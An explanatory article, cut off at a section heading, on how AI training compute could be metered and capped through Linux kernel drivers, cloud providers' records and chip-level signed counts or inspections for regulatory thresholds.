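# Metering and capping AI accelerators through the operating system

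## How programs use an accelerator, and what a compute rule needs to know

An accelerator is a chip built for highly parallel arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU). AI companies train and run their models on thousands of them. The operating system on each machine decides which programs may use the chip, how their work is queued and how much of the chip's memory they may hold. Metering accelerators through the operating system means using that control to record who uses the chips and how much. Capping means refusing, slowing or stopping use beyond a set amount. Operating systems have done both for ordinary processors and memory for decades.

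Some laws and many proposals attach duties to the amount of computing used to train a model, and somebody has to check that amount. The operating system is an attractive place to do this because it already runs on every machine in question, and changing it requires no new chip. Whether it is a good place for a meter depends on how a program's work reaches the accelerator and on exactly what the rules count.

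### From the application to the chip

Most of the arithmetic in training a neural network is multiplying large matrices. A program that does this on an NVIDIA GPU calls CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface, which in turn uses the driver, the software that operates the device. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) describes a driver in two parts: a library that the application loads into its own process, and a kernel driver, which is part of the privileged core of the operating system. The library handles most requests and passes on to the kernel driver only those that require the operating system's privileges.

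The processor enforces the boundary between the two parts. It runs applications and their libraries in user mode, where they can reach only the memory and devices that the kernel has opened to them. It runs the kernel in kernel mode, without that restriction. A program crosses the boundary by making a system call. The program stops, and the kernel takes over at a fixed entry point, checks the request, carries it out or refuses it, and hands control back. Programs usually send device-specific requests through a system call named ioctl. The kernel can count or refuse requests at each crossing, but crossings take time, so driver writers try to keep them out of the parts of a program that run most often.

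Before our program starts, the kernel driver prepares the hardware. The driver loads the GPU's firmware, configures its memory controller, enables interrupts and sets up the command processor that will later dispatch instructions. *Glider* (2014), a paper on restructuring GPU drivers for security, lists this preparation as the first of a driver's three functions. The other two are managing the GPU's resources for applications and isolating those resources from one another.

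When the program first uses the GPU, its library makes a series of system calls to set up access. The kernel driver creates a GPU context, which *GCAPS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines as a virtual address space together with the other state that the GPU keeps for one process. Each process that uses the GPU has its own context. The driver also allocates device memory, which is attached to the accelerator and must hold the matrices before the GPU can multiply them. A copy engine on the GPU then fetches the matrices from the host's main memory.

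The library also needs a command queue, a buffer in memory from which the GPU fetches its next work. NVIDIA calls the queue and its associated state a channel. *VUDA* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running graphics and computation side by side on one GPU, reports that the library requests channels through the kernel driver during initialisation. The kernel driver then assigns each channel to a group and adds the group to a list that the driver controls. The GPU's own scheduler switches between the groups on the list, giving each a slice of time.

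From this point, the library can submit work to the GPU without involving the kernel. To submit the multiplication, it writes the commands into memory that the GPU can read, adds an entry to the queue with their address and length, and moves a pointer forward. It then writes the queue's identifier to the doorbell, a device address used to signal new work to the GPU. This write needs no system call because the kernel driver mapped the doorbell into the process's address space during setup. The GPU fetches the entry, reads the commands and spreads the work over its processing units. When it has finished, it writes an agreed value to an agreed place in memory, which the library can check to see that the result is ready. According to Yan and colleagues, the design is meant to improve speed by avoiding frequent switches between user mode and kernel mode. AMD's GPUs can work in much the same way.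 The Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues* describes how the kernel driver validates and creates a queue, which the application then fills directly.

The kernel therefore has a good record of how a process sets up its use of the accelerator, but a poor one of the work the process then submits. It takes part when a process opens the device, creates a context, obtains a queue or allocates device memory, and it can tie each of those events to a process. But a training job may do nearly all of this in its first minutes and then spend weeks submitting the actual computations.

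### Why rules count computing

One argument for regulating AI through computing is that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world, whereas a chip is a physical object that its holder can keep others from using, and a handful of companies design and make the advanced ones. Another argument is that computing loosely tracks capability. The computing used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the decade the paper surveys, and researchers have found regular mathematical relations between training compute and a model's performance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for verifying rules on training, accepts total training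 compute as an indicator of capability but warns that such relations do not yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do. A compute threshold is therefore an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOPs. This presumption places the model in the class that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model in this class by decision if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

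That threshold is in force, and since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The fines run up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The threshold may change, because the Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds as technology changes. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The copy of the law in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still has 10^25. A higher threshold would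 change how many developers the rule covers, but would not by itself change the quantity that a meter has to supply.

The best-known American threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which took effect in October 2023 and was rescinded in January 2025. It required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, along with their cybersecurity and risk-management practices (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The rescission ended this federal requirement, but not any set by state law.

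Some arithmetic gives the scale. Suppose that an accelerator sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a round number chosen only for illustration. Alone, it would take about 790 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand of them would take 29 days, and to reach 10^26 they would need more than nine months. In general, if n accelerators take part in training a model, the total is

C = r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + … + rₙtₙ

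where t is the time that each accelerator spends on that model and r is its average rate, in FLOP per second, over that time. C belongs to a model. It covers every machine that contributed and, read literally, the whole of the training, including work before and after any interruption. An operating system's records belong to processes on one host. At best they yield the times t for the accelerators in that host, which somebody then has to convert into FLOP and add to the totals from all the others.

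### Rates, shares and totals

A compute rule can require metering without requiring a cap. Neither the EU's presumption nor the American reporting duty forbids anyone to cross the compute threshold, so a reliable count is enough to check compliance. A cap becomes relevant under stricter rules, such as the bans and approval requirements for large training runs that Shavit also considers. O'Gara and colleagues make the same distinction between hardware mechanisms, separating verifiable reports of the compute used from "offline licensing", under which a chip performs operations only while it holds a valid licence.

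Most caps that operating systems provide limit a rate or a share, whereas a training threshold limits a cumulative total.

Linux illustrates the difference. Administrators can gather processes into control groups and set rules for each group. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes several kinds of rule. One is a weight. If two busy groups have weights of 200 and 100, the first gets two thirds of the processor's time and the second gets one third, but if either is idle, the other can use all of it. Another is a limit per period, such as 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. The allowance renews each period for as long as the machine runs. The kernel also counts the total processor time each group has used, but the processor controller has no setting that stops a group when that total reaches a chosen figure.

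Linux offers less for accelerators. It has a controller that lets an administrator cap how many bytes of device memory a group may hold. The cap applies to memory held at one time, so a group that frees a gigabyte can allocate it again. A separate mechanism can allow or refuse a group's access to a device. The documentation lists no general controller for accelerator time, not even one that limits the rate of use. Linux offers somewhat more for metering. The kernel documentation's *DRM client usage stats* defines a common format in which a GPU driver can report, for each client, how much memory it holds and how many nanoseconds each GPU engine has spent busy on the client's work. These readings are meant for monitoring tools. Drivers can choose whether to export them, and a high reading has no consequence for the client.

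Research on sharing GPUs has also focused on who gets the chip now. Xu and colleagues' system gives computation a quota of the GPU's processing units while graphics uses the rest. Wang and colleagues modified NVIDIA's driver for its Tegra chips, which go into robots and vehicles, so that urgent tasks interrupt others. The standard driver gave every process a time slice of the same length and had no setting for users to change it. These aims are sensible on a shared machine, where one program can keep another from running, but they have little to do with how much a program computes in a year.

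If a rule limited each of the ten thousand accelerators in the earlier example to half its time, training would reach 10^25 FLOP in 58 days instead of 29. If the operator then doubled the number of accelerators, it would take 29 days again. A cap on the rate lowers r in the sum above but limits neither the time nor the number of machines, so it does not limit C. It can still be useful to a regulator who needs time to react, because it delays training.

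An administrator could build a cumulative cap from existing parts. A service could add up the busy time that the driver reports, store the total, and, when it reaches a set limit, kill the group's processes and deny the group further access to the device. Linux has the means for each step if the GPU's driver exports the readings, but it does not supply the bookkeeping. The total has to survive restarts, follow a customer from one process to the next, and include what the same customer does on other hosts. The record also has to last as long as the training does, because a program can release memory but cannot give back the FLOP it has used.

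### Tenants and operators

How far anyone can trust such a ledger depends on whose use it records. Rahman and Tajdari, who study how well a monitor can recognise disguised AI training, distinguish two kinds of party that might evade the monitor. A tenant rents accelerators from a cloud provider and controls the software it runs, but not the host's operating system, the hardware or the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical host). An operator runs the machines and controls their whole software stack.

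Restricting a tenant is a normal job for the kernel, which already separates users who do not trust each other. Control groups apply limits down a hierarchy, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, nothing a user does within a delegated group can escape the restrictions set above it. But a tenant who rents a virtual machine usually runs its own kernel inside it. Because that kernel is part of the tenant's software, only the provider's host kernel or hypervisor can hold a count that the tenant cannot edit.

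An operator, by contrast, controls the software that keeps the count. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to verify what a GPU is executing, explains that a party with full control of the host can tamper with the operating system and the hypervisor, read and alter the code and data of any process, and change commands on their way to the GPU. The study's adversary is an attacker who has taken over someone else's machine, but an operator holds the software powers on that list by right. When a company trains a model on its own machines, the count in the kernel is therefore self-reported. It may well be accurate, but a regulator could not tell from the count alone.

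A cloud provider can meter its tenants and report to a government, as a bank reports on its customers, but the government has to trust the provider or have some check on it. When the operator is also the developer, there is no intermediary to meter and report.

### What a meter has to satisfy

Any meter, wherever it sits, must meet four conditions, which follow from the path of a job, the form of the thresholds and the powers of the two parties.

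1. The meter registers the work. A count of system calls fails this if the work goes from the application to the chip without them.
2. The metered party cannot alter the meter or its record. For a tenant, that means keeping the count outside the software it rents space for. For an operator, it means keeping the count outside everything that the host's software can change.
3. The meter's unit matches the rule. Thresholds use cumulative FLOP per model, whereas operating systems record time, memory and processes. Even for ordinary processors, Linux measures shares in time without regard to how fast the processor's clock is running.
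4. The meter covers every relevant machine. A developer can divide a training run among several providers, each of which then records an unremarkable amount.

The fourth condition is easy to underrate because it concerns machines outside the metering system. Shavit made it one of the three parts of his scheme, in which chip-producing countries would track the supply chain so that nobody could acquire accelerators and leave them out of the total. He conceded that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his scheme requires, and that inspectors could not reliably detect training runs small enough to use only these unmonitored chips.

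The three main proposals put the meter in different places, so each starts out meeting different conditions. A meter in the kernel can attribute use to a process or a customer, and on a provider's host a tenant cannot rewrite the kernel, though an operator can. A meter in the chip is close to the work and, with suitable protection, out of reach of the host's software, but it works only on chips that contain it. Instruments outside the machine, such as a power meter on its supply, need no cooperation from the host's operating system and can measure old chips as well as new ones. However, they give the least direct measure of FLOP, because whoever reads them has to infer from watts what the machine was computing.

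## The case for metering in the kernel

A cloud provider can begin metering its tenants on the machines it already runs. A program cannot start using an accelerator until the kernel sets up its access, so the kernel can refuse it. The kernel also records which user owns each process, so it can attribute the use to that user. The provider can change how the kernel handles access requests with a software update, without changing the tenants' programs.

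Such a meter can calculate a tenant's GPU-hours by recording when the tenant acquires and releases each GPU. It does not have to record every matrix multiplication, since providers already bill by how long a customer holds the hardware.

### The provider as record keeper and enforcer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the institutional half of the case. It argues that governments that want to oversee the most capable models depend largely on what developers report about themselves. But training such a model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, and many developers rent them because data centres are so expensive to build. One provider typically serves several developers, so a rule addressed to providers reaches many of the relevant companies through a few firms that already hold much of the information. The paper compares providers to airlines, which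 have to identify their passengers, keep records of them and sometimes refuse to let them board.

One of the four roles the paper gives providers is to keep records of who used how much hardware. Providers already do this for billing and maintenance, so the paper rates the role as highly feasible. It also judges that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify the billing record of which machines they rented and for how long.

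As verifiers, providers would check customers' declarations against evidence from the machines. The most relevant part of this role here is what Heim and colleagues call compute accounting, which they say can be done in two ways. A provider can use its billing data alone to estimate compute, multiplying the peak speed of the rented accelerators by the rental time and an assumed utilisation rate. Or it can measure compute using the accelerators' performance counters, which register events such as executed instructions. Privileged software on the host, such as a hypervisor or the kernel, can collect the readings.

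A customer's total compute is useful to a provider even if the provider doesn't know what the customer was computing. If the total is below a threshold, no single training run by that customer on the provider's machines can have crossed it. For the billing estimate, this holds only if the provider assumes full utilisation, since a lower assumed figure could be too low. The provider then needs workload classification, or telling training from other uses, only for the few customers whose totals reach the threshold.

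As enforcers, providers would restrict customers who break a rule. Cutting off an account is highly feasible, according to the paper, because providers control their hardware both physically and through management software and use this power widely. They could also take milder steps, such as slowing a workload, reducing the number of machines, or withholding a large cluster until the developer shows that it has notified the government of its training run. But the paper finds that providers cannot currently act against one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A quota on accelerator use avoids this problem because it applies to the account, and the readings behind it show how much the customer computed without exposing the model or the training data.

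These feasibility ratings are based on six interviews with providers, held between October 2023 and February 2024, and on published policies and research, not on a trial. The argument also supports metering by the provider in general, not only in the kernel. A provider that rents out whole machines can use its invoices to calculate the maximum GPU-hours a tenant could have used. A kernel meter is useful when several tenants share a machine or a GPU, when a rule applies to time in use rather than time rented, or when something on the host has to stop the work promptly.

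### What Linux can count

Most GPU drivers in the Linux kernel belong to a subsystem called the Direct Rendering Manager (DRM). A program that wants to use the GPU opens a device file, and the driver treats each opening as a client. The client usage statistics are a short text for each client, with one reading per line. The readings defined in the Linux kernel documentation include a client number and the time each engine was busy, in nanoseconds and in clock cycles.

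Busy cycles account for an engine's clock frequency, which busy nanoseconds do not. An engine that is busy for a full hour at half its maximum frequency can do about half as much work as it would at full frequency. Suppose that its maximum is 2 gigahertz, or 7.2 × 10^12 cycles an hour. If the driver reports 3.6 × 10^12 busy cycles for that hour, the engine delivered 50% of its capacity, regardless of its busy time. A driver can export the maximum frequency alongside the cycles so that monitoring tools can do this calculation.

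The format lists memory by region, separating device memory from the host's main memory. For each region, it gives the total size of a client's buffers and how much of that is shared with other clients, is present in the region, may be discarded by the kernel, and is in use by an engine at that moment. These figures do not measure computation, but they can serve as a cross-check, because a tenant that keeps the memory of eight GPUs nearly full for a month is unlikely to have left them idle.

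A program that uses these statistics to record usage has to follow some rules. Two processes can share one open file, so the program has to match client numbers to avoid counting the same work twice. A reading may briefly fall below an earlier one, and the program should then keep the higher value until the readings catch up. One line may also cover a group of identical engines, so its busy time can grow faster than wall-clock time. A more serious problem for metering is that the only line every driver has to supply is its own name, so a driver can leave out the usage figures.

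Linux's cap on device memory comes from the dmem controller. Lankhorst, Vock and Ripard (2024), in *kernel/cgroup*, submitted the code, which became part of Linux in early 2025. The controller works as follows:

1. The GPU driver registers each region of device memory with the controller, giving its size.
2. When a process asks for device memory, the driver first tries to charge the amount to the process's control group.
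3. If the charge would take the group over its limit, the controller refuses it and tells the driver which group's limit was in the way. The driver can then evict some of that group's buffers and try again.
4. When the process frees the memory, the driver removes the charge.

Administrators set the limit by writing a number of bytes to a file called dmem.max. Two other files protect a group's memory from other groups. The kernel does not evict memory below the amount in dmem.min, but it can override the weaker protection of dmem.low when memory is short. The file dmem.current shows how much memory the group holds now. In the patch's example, an administrator limits a group to 1 gibibyte on an Intel card with about 7.9 gibibytes of device memory.

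The developers wanted the controller partly because of long computations. Some GPUs cannot interrupt such a job and later resume it, so if the driver takes away a buffer that the job is using, the job fails. A job can protect itself by pinning all of its buffers, but then one user can fill the entire memory and leave none for anyone else. Control groups let an administrator divide the memory so that jobs can run side by side. In the conference slides *drm/cgroup memory management*, Airlie, a Red Hat developer, traces the new interest in control groups to AI servers with eight GPUs each. He also points out that when one process's allocation pushes another's buffer out of device memory and into main memory, the patches leave open which process's usage should include that main memory.

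A memory limit that applies only to future allocations is of little use for governance metering, because a training job takes its memory at the start and keeps it. Until recently, the dmem cgroup controller had this weakness, and setting dmem.max below what a group already held failed without an error message. *Add reclaim to the dmem cgroup controller* (Hellström, 2026), a patch series whose eighth version appeared on July 23, 2026, makes the kernel try to move the group's buffers out of device memory until the group fits under the new limit, and report an error if it cannot. A provider could then force out a tenant that has exhausted its allowance by lowering its memory limit, although on hardware that cannot recover from the loss of a buffer, this would amount to killing the job.

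Hellström names two drivers that work with dmem, xe for Intel's GPUs and amdgpu for AMD's, but does not name NVIDIA's. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *gpu_ext*, note that NVIDIA's production drivers bypass the Linux kernel's standard interfaces, so a provider with NVIDIA hardware should not count on either the dmem limits or the common usage statistics. This is a considerable gap, because the proposal's main attraction is that it works on existing machines. Software can fill the gap, but either NVIDIA would have to supply it or the provider would have to modify the kernel part of NVIDIA's driver.

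### Whose work runs next

Memory limits decide what a tenant can hold. To control how long it computes, the kernel needs some hold over the queues.

A kernel-managed queue gives the kernel control over each job sent to the accelerator. The application makes a system call for each job, and the driver puts the job into that client's software queue. A scheduler in the kernel then chooses which job goes to the hardware next. It can delay, reorder or reject jobs, and it can time each one from start to finish. User-mode queues don't give the kernel this control. Researchers have also tried an intermediate arrangement called disengaged scheduling, in which applications submit work directly to the hardware most of the time and the kernel intervenes at intervals.

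One proposed design for the kernel's scheduler already contains something close to a meter. The fair scheduler that Tvrtko Ursulin, a developer at the software company Igalia, proposed for DRM picks the queue that has used the least GPU time, adjusted for priority. It therefore has to keep a running total for every queue, which it uses to compare clients. A cap would need the same kind of total, but recorded without the priority adjustment and compared with an allowance.

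Mainline Linux cannot yet limit a control group's GPU time, though developers have repeatedly tried to add this feature. In *drmcg: Add initial support for tracking gpu time usage*, Welty (2021) proposed that drivers add each user's execution time to a total for that user's control group whenever a piece of work finishes or the GPU switches to another context. Administrators could have read the total, in microseconds, from a file. The developers' patch tracker now lists the proposal as archived.

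A later attempt, Tvrtko Ursulin's *DRM scheduling cgroup controller*, divides GPU time by weight. The controller periodically queries each client for the GPU time it has used, compares that with a budget, and notifies the driver about clients that have exceeded it. In his example, a desktop's applications together use 80% of the GPU. A browser in the foreground has a weight of 100 and a game in the background has a weight of 10, so the game's budget is 80% × 10/110, or 7.3% of the GPU. The game is using 70%, so the driver lowers its priority.

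Ursulin tested this with Intel's and AMD's drivers. Clients with lower weights got less of the GPU, as intended, but not in proportion to their weights. The controller was also slow to react because it checked only every two seconds. He presents the controller as a way to improve the experience of desktop users and does not promise precise control. An earlier patch of his, *Introduce weight based drm cgroup control* (Ursulin, 2023), states that it does not guarantee that the limit will be enforced.

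Ursulin posted a complete rewrite in May 2025 and another version that September, still as a request for comments. In the September version, drivers would have to opt in (Ursulin, 2025, *Add scheduling weight callback*). Krummrich (2025), in a reply to the series, wanted GPU vendors to say what kind of interface they need. The rewrite depends on the fair scheduler, which the kernel's developers dropped as the default shortly before the final release of Linux 7.2. They went back to running jobs in order of arrival because users had reported severe slowdowns and frozen desktops under heavy load, according to Linux Journal's *Linux 7.2 Reverts DRM Scheduler Change After Serious GPU Regressions*.

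Even if Linux adopted the controller, it would divide GPU time among current users without capping anyone's total use. But a cumulative cap would need most of the same mechanism. It also has to add up the GPU time used by every client in a group, compare the total with a limit, and get the driver to act on the result. Kernel developers have built and tested these connections on two vendors' hardware, so a cumulative cap is a familiar engineering problem, at least where the kernel manages the queues.

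### Adding control to NVIDIA's driver

The nearest thing to a kernel meter for NVIDIA's GPUs is gpu_ext, a research system. Zheng and colleagues built it on the kernel part of NVIDIA's driver, whose source code the company publishes. They added about 100 lines at the points where the driver makes decisions about memory and scheduling. At each of these hooks, the driver can call a policy, a short program that the administrator supplies. Policies use eBPF, a Linux facility for loading small programs into a running kernel. A verifier first checks that the policy's loops end and that it touches only the memory it is allowed to. The administrator can replace a policy without restarting the kernel or the applications.

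The most important hook for metering runs when the driver sets up a new group of command queues. The policy can set the group's priority and the length of its time slice, or reject the group. Applications need these queues before they can submit work, so rejecting the group keeps a tenant out without involving the kernel in each submission. The driver writes the priority and time slice into structures that the GPU's firmware reads, so they apply whether or not the application cooperates. A policy can also call a function that requests that the driver interrupt a running group.

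A second component of gpu_ext runs on the GPU. It intercepts GPU programs as an application loads them and inserts small pieces of checking or measuring code, for example where a program starts, ends or reads memory. This code can provide information that isn't available to the host's driver, such as how evenly the work is spread over the chip.

The two components slow programs by very different amounts. With the driver's hooks switched on but no policy attached, two benchmark programs ran less than 0.2% slower. That figure excludes the work of the policy itself, but a policy that runs only when a queue opens or closes would add little. Measurement on the GPU slowed a small language model by 3% to 14%, depending on the tool. NVBit, an existing instrumentation tool, slowed it by 85% or more in the same tests, but even 3% to 14% would be a large slowdown for a training run that takes months.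 A meter that only needs to know when queues open and close could do without measurement on the GPU.

In one experiment, six processes competed for a GPU. Two urgent processes got time slices of one second, and four background processes got slices of 200 microseconds. The 99th-percentile delay before urgent work started fell by 95%, and the background processes completed as much work as before. The applications didn't have to be modified, so this is reasonable evidence that policies in the driver can govern programs that weren't written to work with them. However, the tests used one consumer GPU and one older data-centre GPU, and a cluster of thousands may present other problems.

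Zheng and colleagues designed gpu_ext to make GPUs faster, and it achieved up to 4.8 times the throughput on one workload. In keeping with that aim, it treats policies as code that may contain mistakes and trusts the administrator who loads them. These security assumptions suit a provider metering its tenants.

### Scheduling in a layer above the driver

*LithOS* (Coppock, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes control of GPU programs before they reach the hardware. It supplies a library that imitates the programming interface of NVIDIA's driver, so applications hand their GPU programs to LithOS instead. Despite its name, it does not replace Linux. LithOS holds each program in its own queue and decides when to send it to the GPU and which of the chip's processing clusters should run it. It sends only a little work at a time, because a program's priority and share of the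 chip are fixed once it has gone to the hardware.

Some GPU programs run for many milliseconds and would delay everything queued behind them. LithOS splits them up without access to their source code. A GPU program consists of many blocks that can run separately, so LithOS launches the same program several times, running only some of the blocks each time. A program with 64 blocks might run first with blocks 0 to 31 and then with blocks 32 to 63. Between the two launches, LithOS can give the GPU to another user.

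LithOS lets an administrator assign each application a quota of processing clusters. The quota guarantees a share of the chip for as long as the application has work, and LithOS lends out idle clusters, so the quota is more like the weights and rates of ordinary operating systems than a cumulative cap. LithOS also records how long each GPU program takes and how many clusters it has, because it uses past running times to predict future ones. Multiplying the two would give a finer unit than the GPU-hour. A tenant that occupied a quarter of the chip for an hour would be charged for a quarter of a GPU-hour, which a meter based on open queues could not calculate.

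The purpose was again efficiency. The researchers found that a group of GPUs serving advertisements at Meta was busy only 27% of the time on average, and they wanted several applications to share a chip without interfering with each other. On an NVIDIA A100, splitting GPU programs reduced throughput by 10%. Giving each GPU program only as many clusters as it could use well reduced performance by about 4% and freed about a quarter of the GPU's capacity. Adjusting the clock frequency to the work saved about a quarter of the energy and raised the longest response times by 7%. A meter would need none of these three features. It would need only the queues and the record of running times, and the paper does not report their overhead separately.

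LithOS gets its detailed view by running between the application and the driver, outside the kernel. A provider using it to enforce a limit would have to stop tenants from bypassing LithOS by loading NVIDIA's original library. The kernel could help by letting only LithOS open the device, but the published prototype was not built to withstand an uncooperative tenant.

### Assembling a meter

From these parts a provider could assemble a governance meter in six steps.

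| Step | What exists | What somebody has to build |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | Process ownership, control groups, customer accounts | A check that links all of a customer's accounts to one legal person |
| Read the counters | Usage statistics from drivers that export them; hours in billing records | A collector that misses no client, and equivalent readings from NVIDIA's production driver |
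| Add up the readings | Welty's archived proposal for a total per control group | A ledger that covers all processes and hosts and survives reboots |
| Compare the total with a signed allowance | Ordinary digital signatures | The allowance itself, an authority to issue it, and the comparison |
| Refuse new queues | Rules on device access in Linux; the rejection hook in gpu_ext, as a prototype | A production version that consults the ledger |
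| Suspend existing queues | Killing the tenant's processes; interruption in gpu_ext, as a prototype | A suspension that lasts until the tenant has a new allowance |

The proposals and systems described above include no reported case of a provider or government using kernel metering to enforce a compute rule. The parts range from billing systems in daily use to laboratory prototypes.

When the provider starts a tenant's job, it identifies the job's processes by placing them in a control group reserved for that tenant. Any processes the job creates later stay in the group. This works directly when tenants run containers on the provider's own kernel. With virtual machines, the provider counts usage from the host. It may only be able to tell one virtual machine from another there, but that is enough to apply a quota to the tenant as a whole.

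The provider then has to choose whether to charge for all the time a tenant has a GPU at its disposal or only for the time the GPU is busy. The first is simpler and harder to dispute, but the second is fairer to a tenant whose GPUs often wait for data. Measuring busy time requires the driver's statistics, which are tied to an open device file, so if a process exits between two readings, the collector loses whatever the process did since the last one. Welty's approach would avoid this loss because the driver itself adds the time to the group's account as the work finishes. The collector should also measure time on only one engine per GPU. Otherwise, an hour in which a GPU calculates and copies data at the same time would count as two.

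The ledger has to identify usage by tenant, because client numbers lose their meaning when a machine restarts. The meter writes each tenant's total to permanent storage at short intervals, preferably on another machine. After a reboot, it reads the total back before it gives that tenant access to the GPU again. A crash erases at most one interval of records.

An allowance could be a small file that lists the tenant, the number of GPU-hours and the period when they are valid. A regulator, or a licensing office at the provider, signs the file with a private key, and the meter checks the signature with the matching public key. This prevents anyone who handles the file from raising the number. The file also needs a serial number so that a tenant cannot use the same allowance twice. Neither the signature nor the serial number protects the meter's code or ledger, which the host's administrator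 still controls.

Refusing new queues is the gentler way to enforce the allowance, since it lets current work finish. But it may achieve very little against a training job that already has all the queues it needs, so the meter must also be able to stop existing queues. Killing the processes is a crude way to do this. Developers normally save a training run's state at intervals, so a tenant that gets a warning in time can save once more and lose almost nothing.

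Suppose a tenant has an allowance of 5,000 GPU-hours and uses eight GPUs continuously, which adds 192 GPU-hours to the total every day. If the host reboots after ten days, the meter reads back the saved total of 1,920 and continues from there. It warns the tenant at 4,000 GPU-hours, late on the 21st day. The total reaches 5,000 after 625 hours, or 26 days and one hour, and the driver then refuses new queues and suspends the existing ones. If the meter takes a reading every minute, the tenant can exceed the allowance by at most 8/60 of a GPU-hour, or about 0.13. Restarting the job every day or dividing it among several processes doesn't extend the allowance, because all the usage counts towards the same total. If the provider counts only busy time and the GPUs are busy 60% of the time, the allowance lasts 43 days.

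This tenant is far below a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At the illustrative rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, its 5,000 GPU-hours come to 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 6.9 million GPU-hours. A tenant working on that scale with ten thousand GPUs, eight to a host, would occupy 1,250 hosts, each with its own kernel and count.

The provider would then keep one central ledger and let each host draw on it in small amounts, for instance 8 GPU-hours at a time, enough for one hour. The ledger deducts each amount before the host uses it, so the tenant cannot exceed the allowance by running on many hosts at once. A host that loses contact with the ledger stops within the hour. At any moment the hosts together hold at most 10,000 drawn but unused GPU-hours, about 0.14% of the total. The scale of the run also helps with enforcement, because machines training a large model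 usually all exchange results at every step, so the provider could halt the entire run by suspending the queues on a few of them.

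## The case for metering in the chip

A provider can use a kernel meter to hold its tenants to a quota, but a company that trains models on its own machines can replace the kernel. Advocates of metering in the chip want to count usage at a level below any software the operator can replace.

The chip's circuits and its firmware, the software that runs on the chip itself, are below the kernel. An operator can install new firmware, but a chip with secure boot will not start unless the manufacturer has signed the firmware, so the operator cannot run a version it has altered.

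### Logs and random inspections

Shavit's 2023 proposal was the first detailed version of the idea. In it, chips record what they were training but don't count operations. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from its memory. It then computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that other data would almost never share. The firmware stores the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The developer keeps the copy. The moments are random so that the developer can't predict them and swap in innocuous weights just beforehand.

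The developer also has to keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the matching weights and a transcript of training that would lead to them. Inspectors can use the transcript to work out how much computing went into the whole model, whereas a plain count of operations covers only a single chip.

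Inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose that a developer used a share q of its chips for a forbidden run lasting T days, and that each chip saves f snapshots a day on average. The chance that a chip in the run saved at least one is 1 − e^(−fT), so a randomly chosen chip gives the run away with probability

π = q(1 − e^(−fT))

To catch the run with probability p, inspectors have to examine at least

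s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − π)

chips in that period. Shavit's example is a developer with 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs and a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. At full speed, about 3,800 of the chips could finish it in 30 days, so q is 3.8%. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips hold evidence and π is 3.6%. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors need 63 chips in the 30 days, or roughly 770 a year. A run the size of GPT-3's, about thirty times smaller, would take 24,300 inspections a year.

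These figures assume that the developer keeps training until it has used at least twice the forbidden amount of compute, because a snapshot taken before the run crosses the threshold doesn't prove a violation. To catch smaller violations, inspectors can halve the amount of compute they look for and examine about twice as many chips. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

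The scheme depends on solving some open problems. Inspectors need a way to check a transcript without repeating the training or seeing the developer's secrets. The firmware also cannot reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit's scheme would have to exempt some chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and puts transcript checks among those that still need research and lack working prototypes.

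### Signed counts

Many later proposals count work and leave the weights alone. In the compute accounting that O'Gara and colleagues describe, meters on the chip record clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and a protected part of the chip collects the readings. Each chip signs its readings with its own private key, and the regulator already holds the matching public key. The host's kernel can carry the signed readings to the regulator, but it cannot change a number without invalidating the signature.

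In this design, the chip signs usage reports but does nothing when usage reaches the limit. The regulator adds up the reports and decides what to do, which would suit a rule that only requires reporting. O'Gara and colleagues list several things the chip could meter, including memory transfers, traffic between chips, energy, clock cycles and how often the arithmetic units are used. Modern GPUs already track many of these.

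However, a signature proves only that a reading came from a particular chip. If a developer trains on 10,000 chips but sends in reports from only 8,000, every signature is valid but the total is a fifth too low. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want regulators to be able to verify which chips made up a cluster as well as what each chip did.

### Licences that run out

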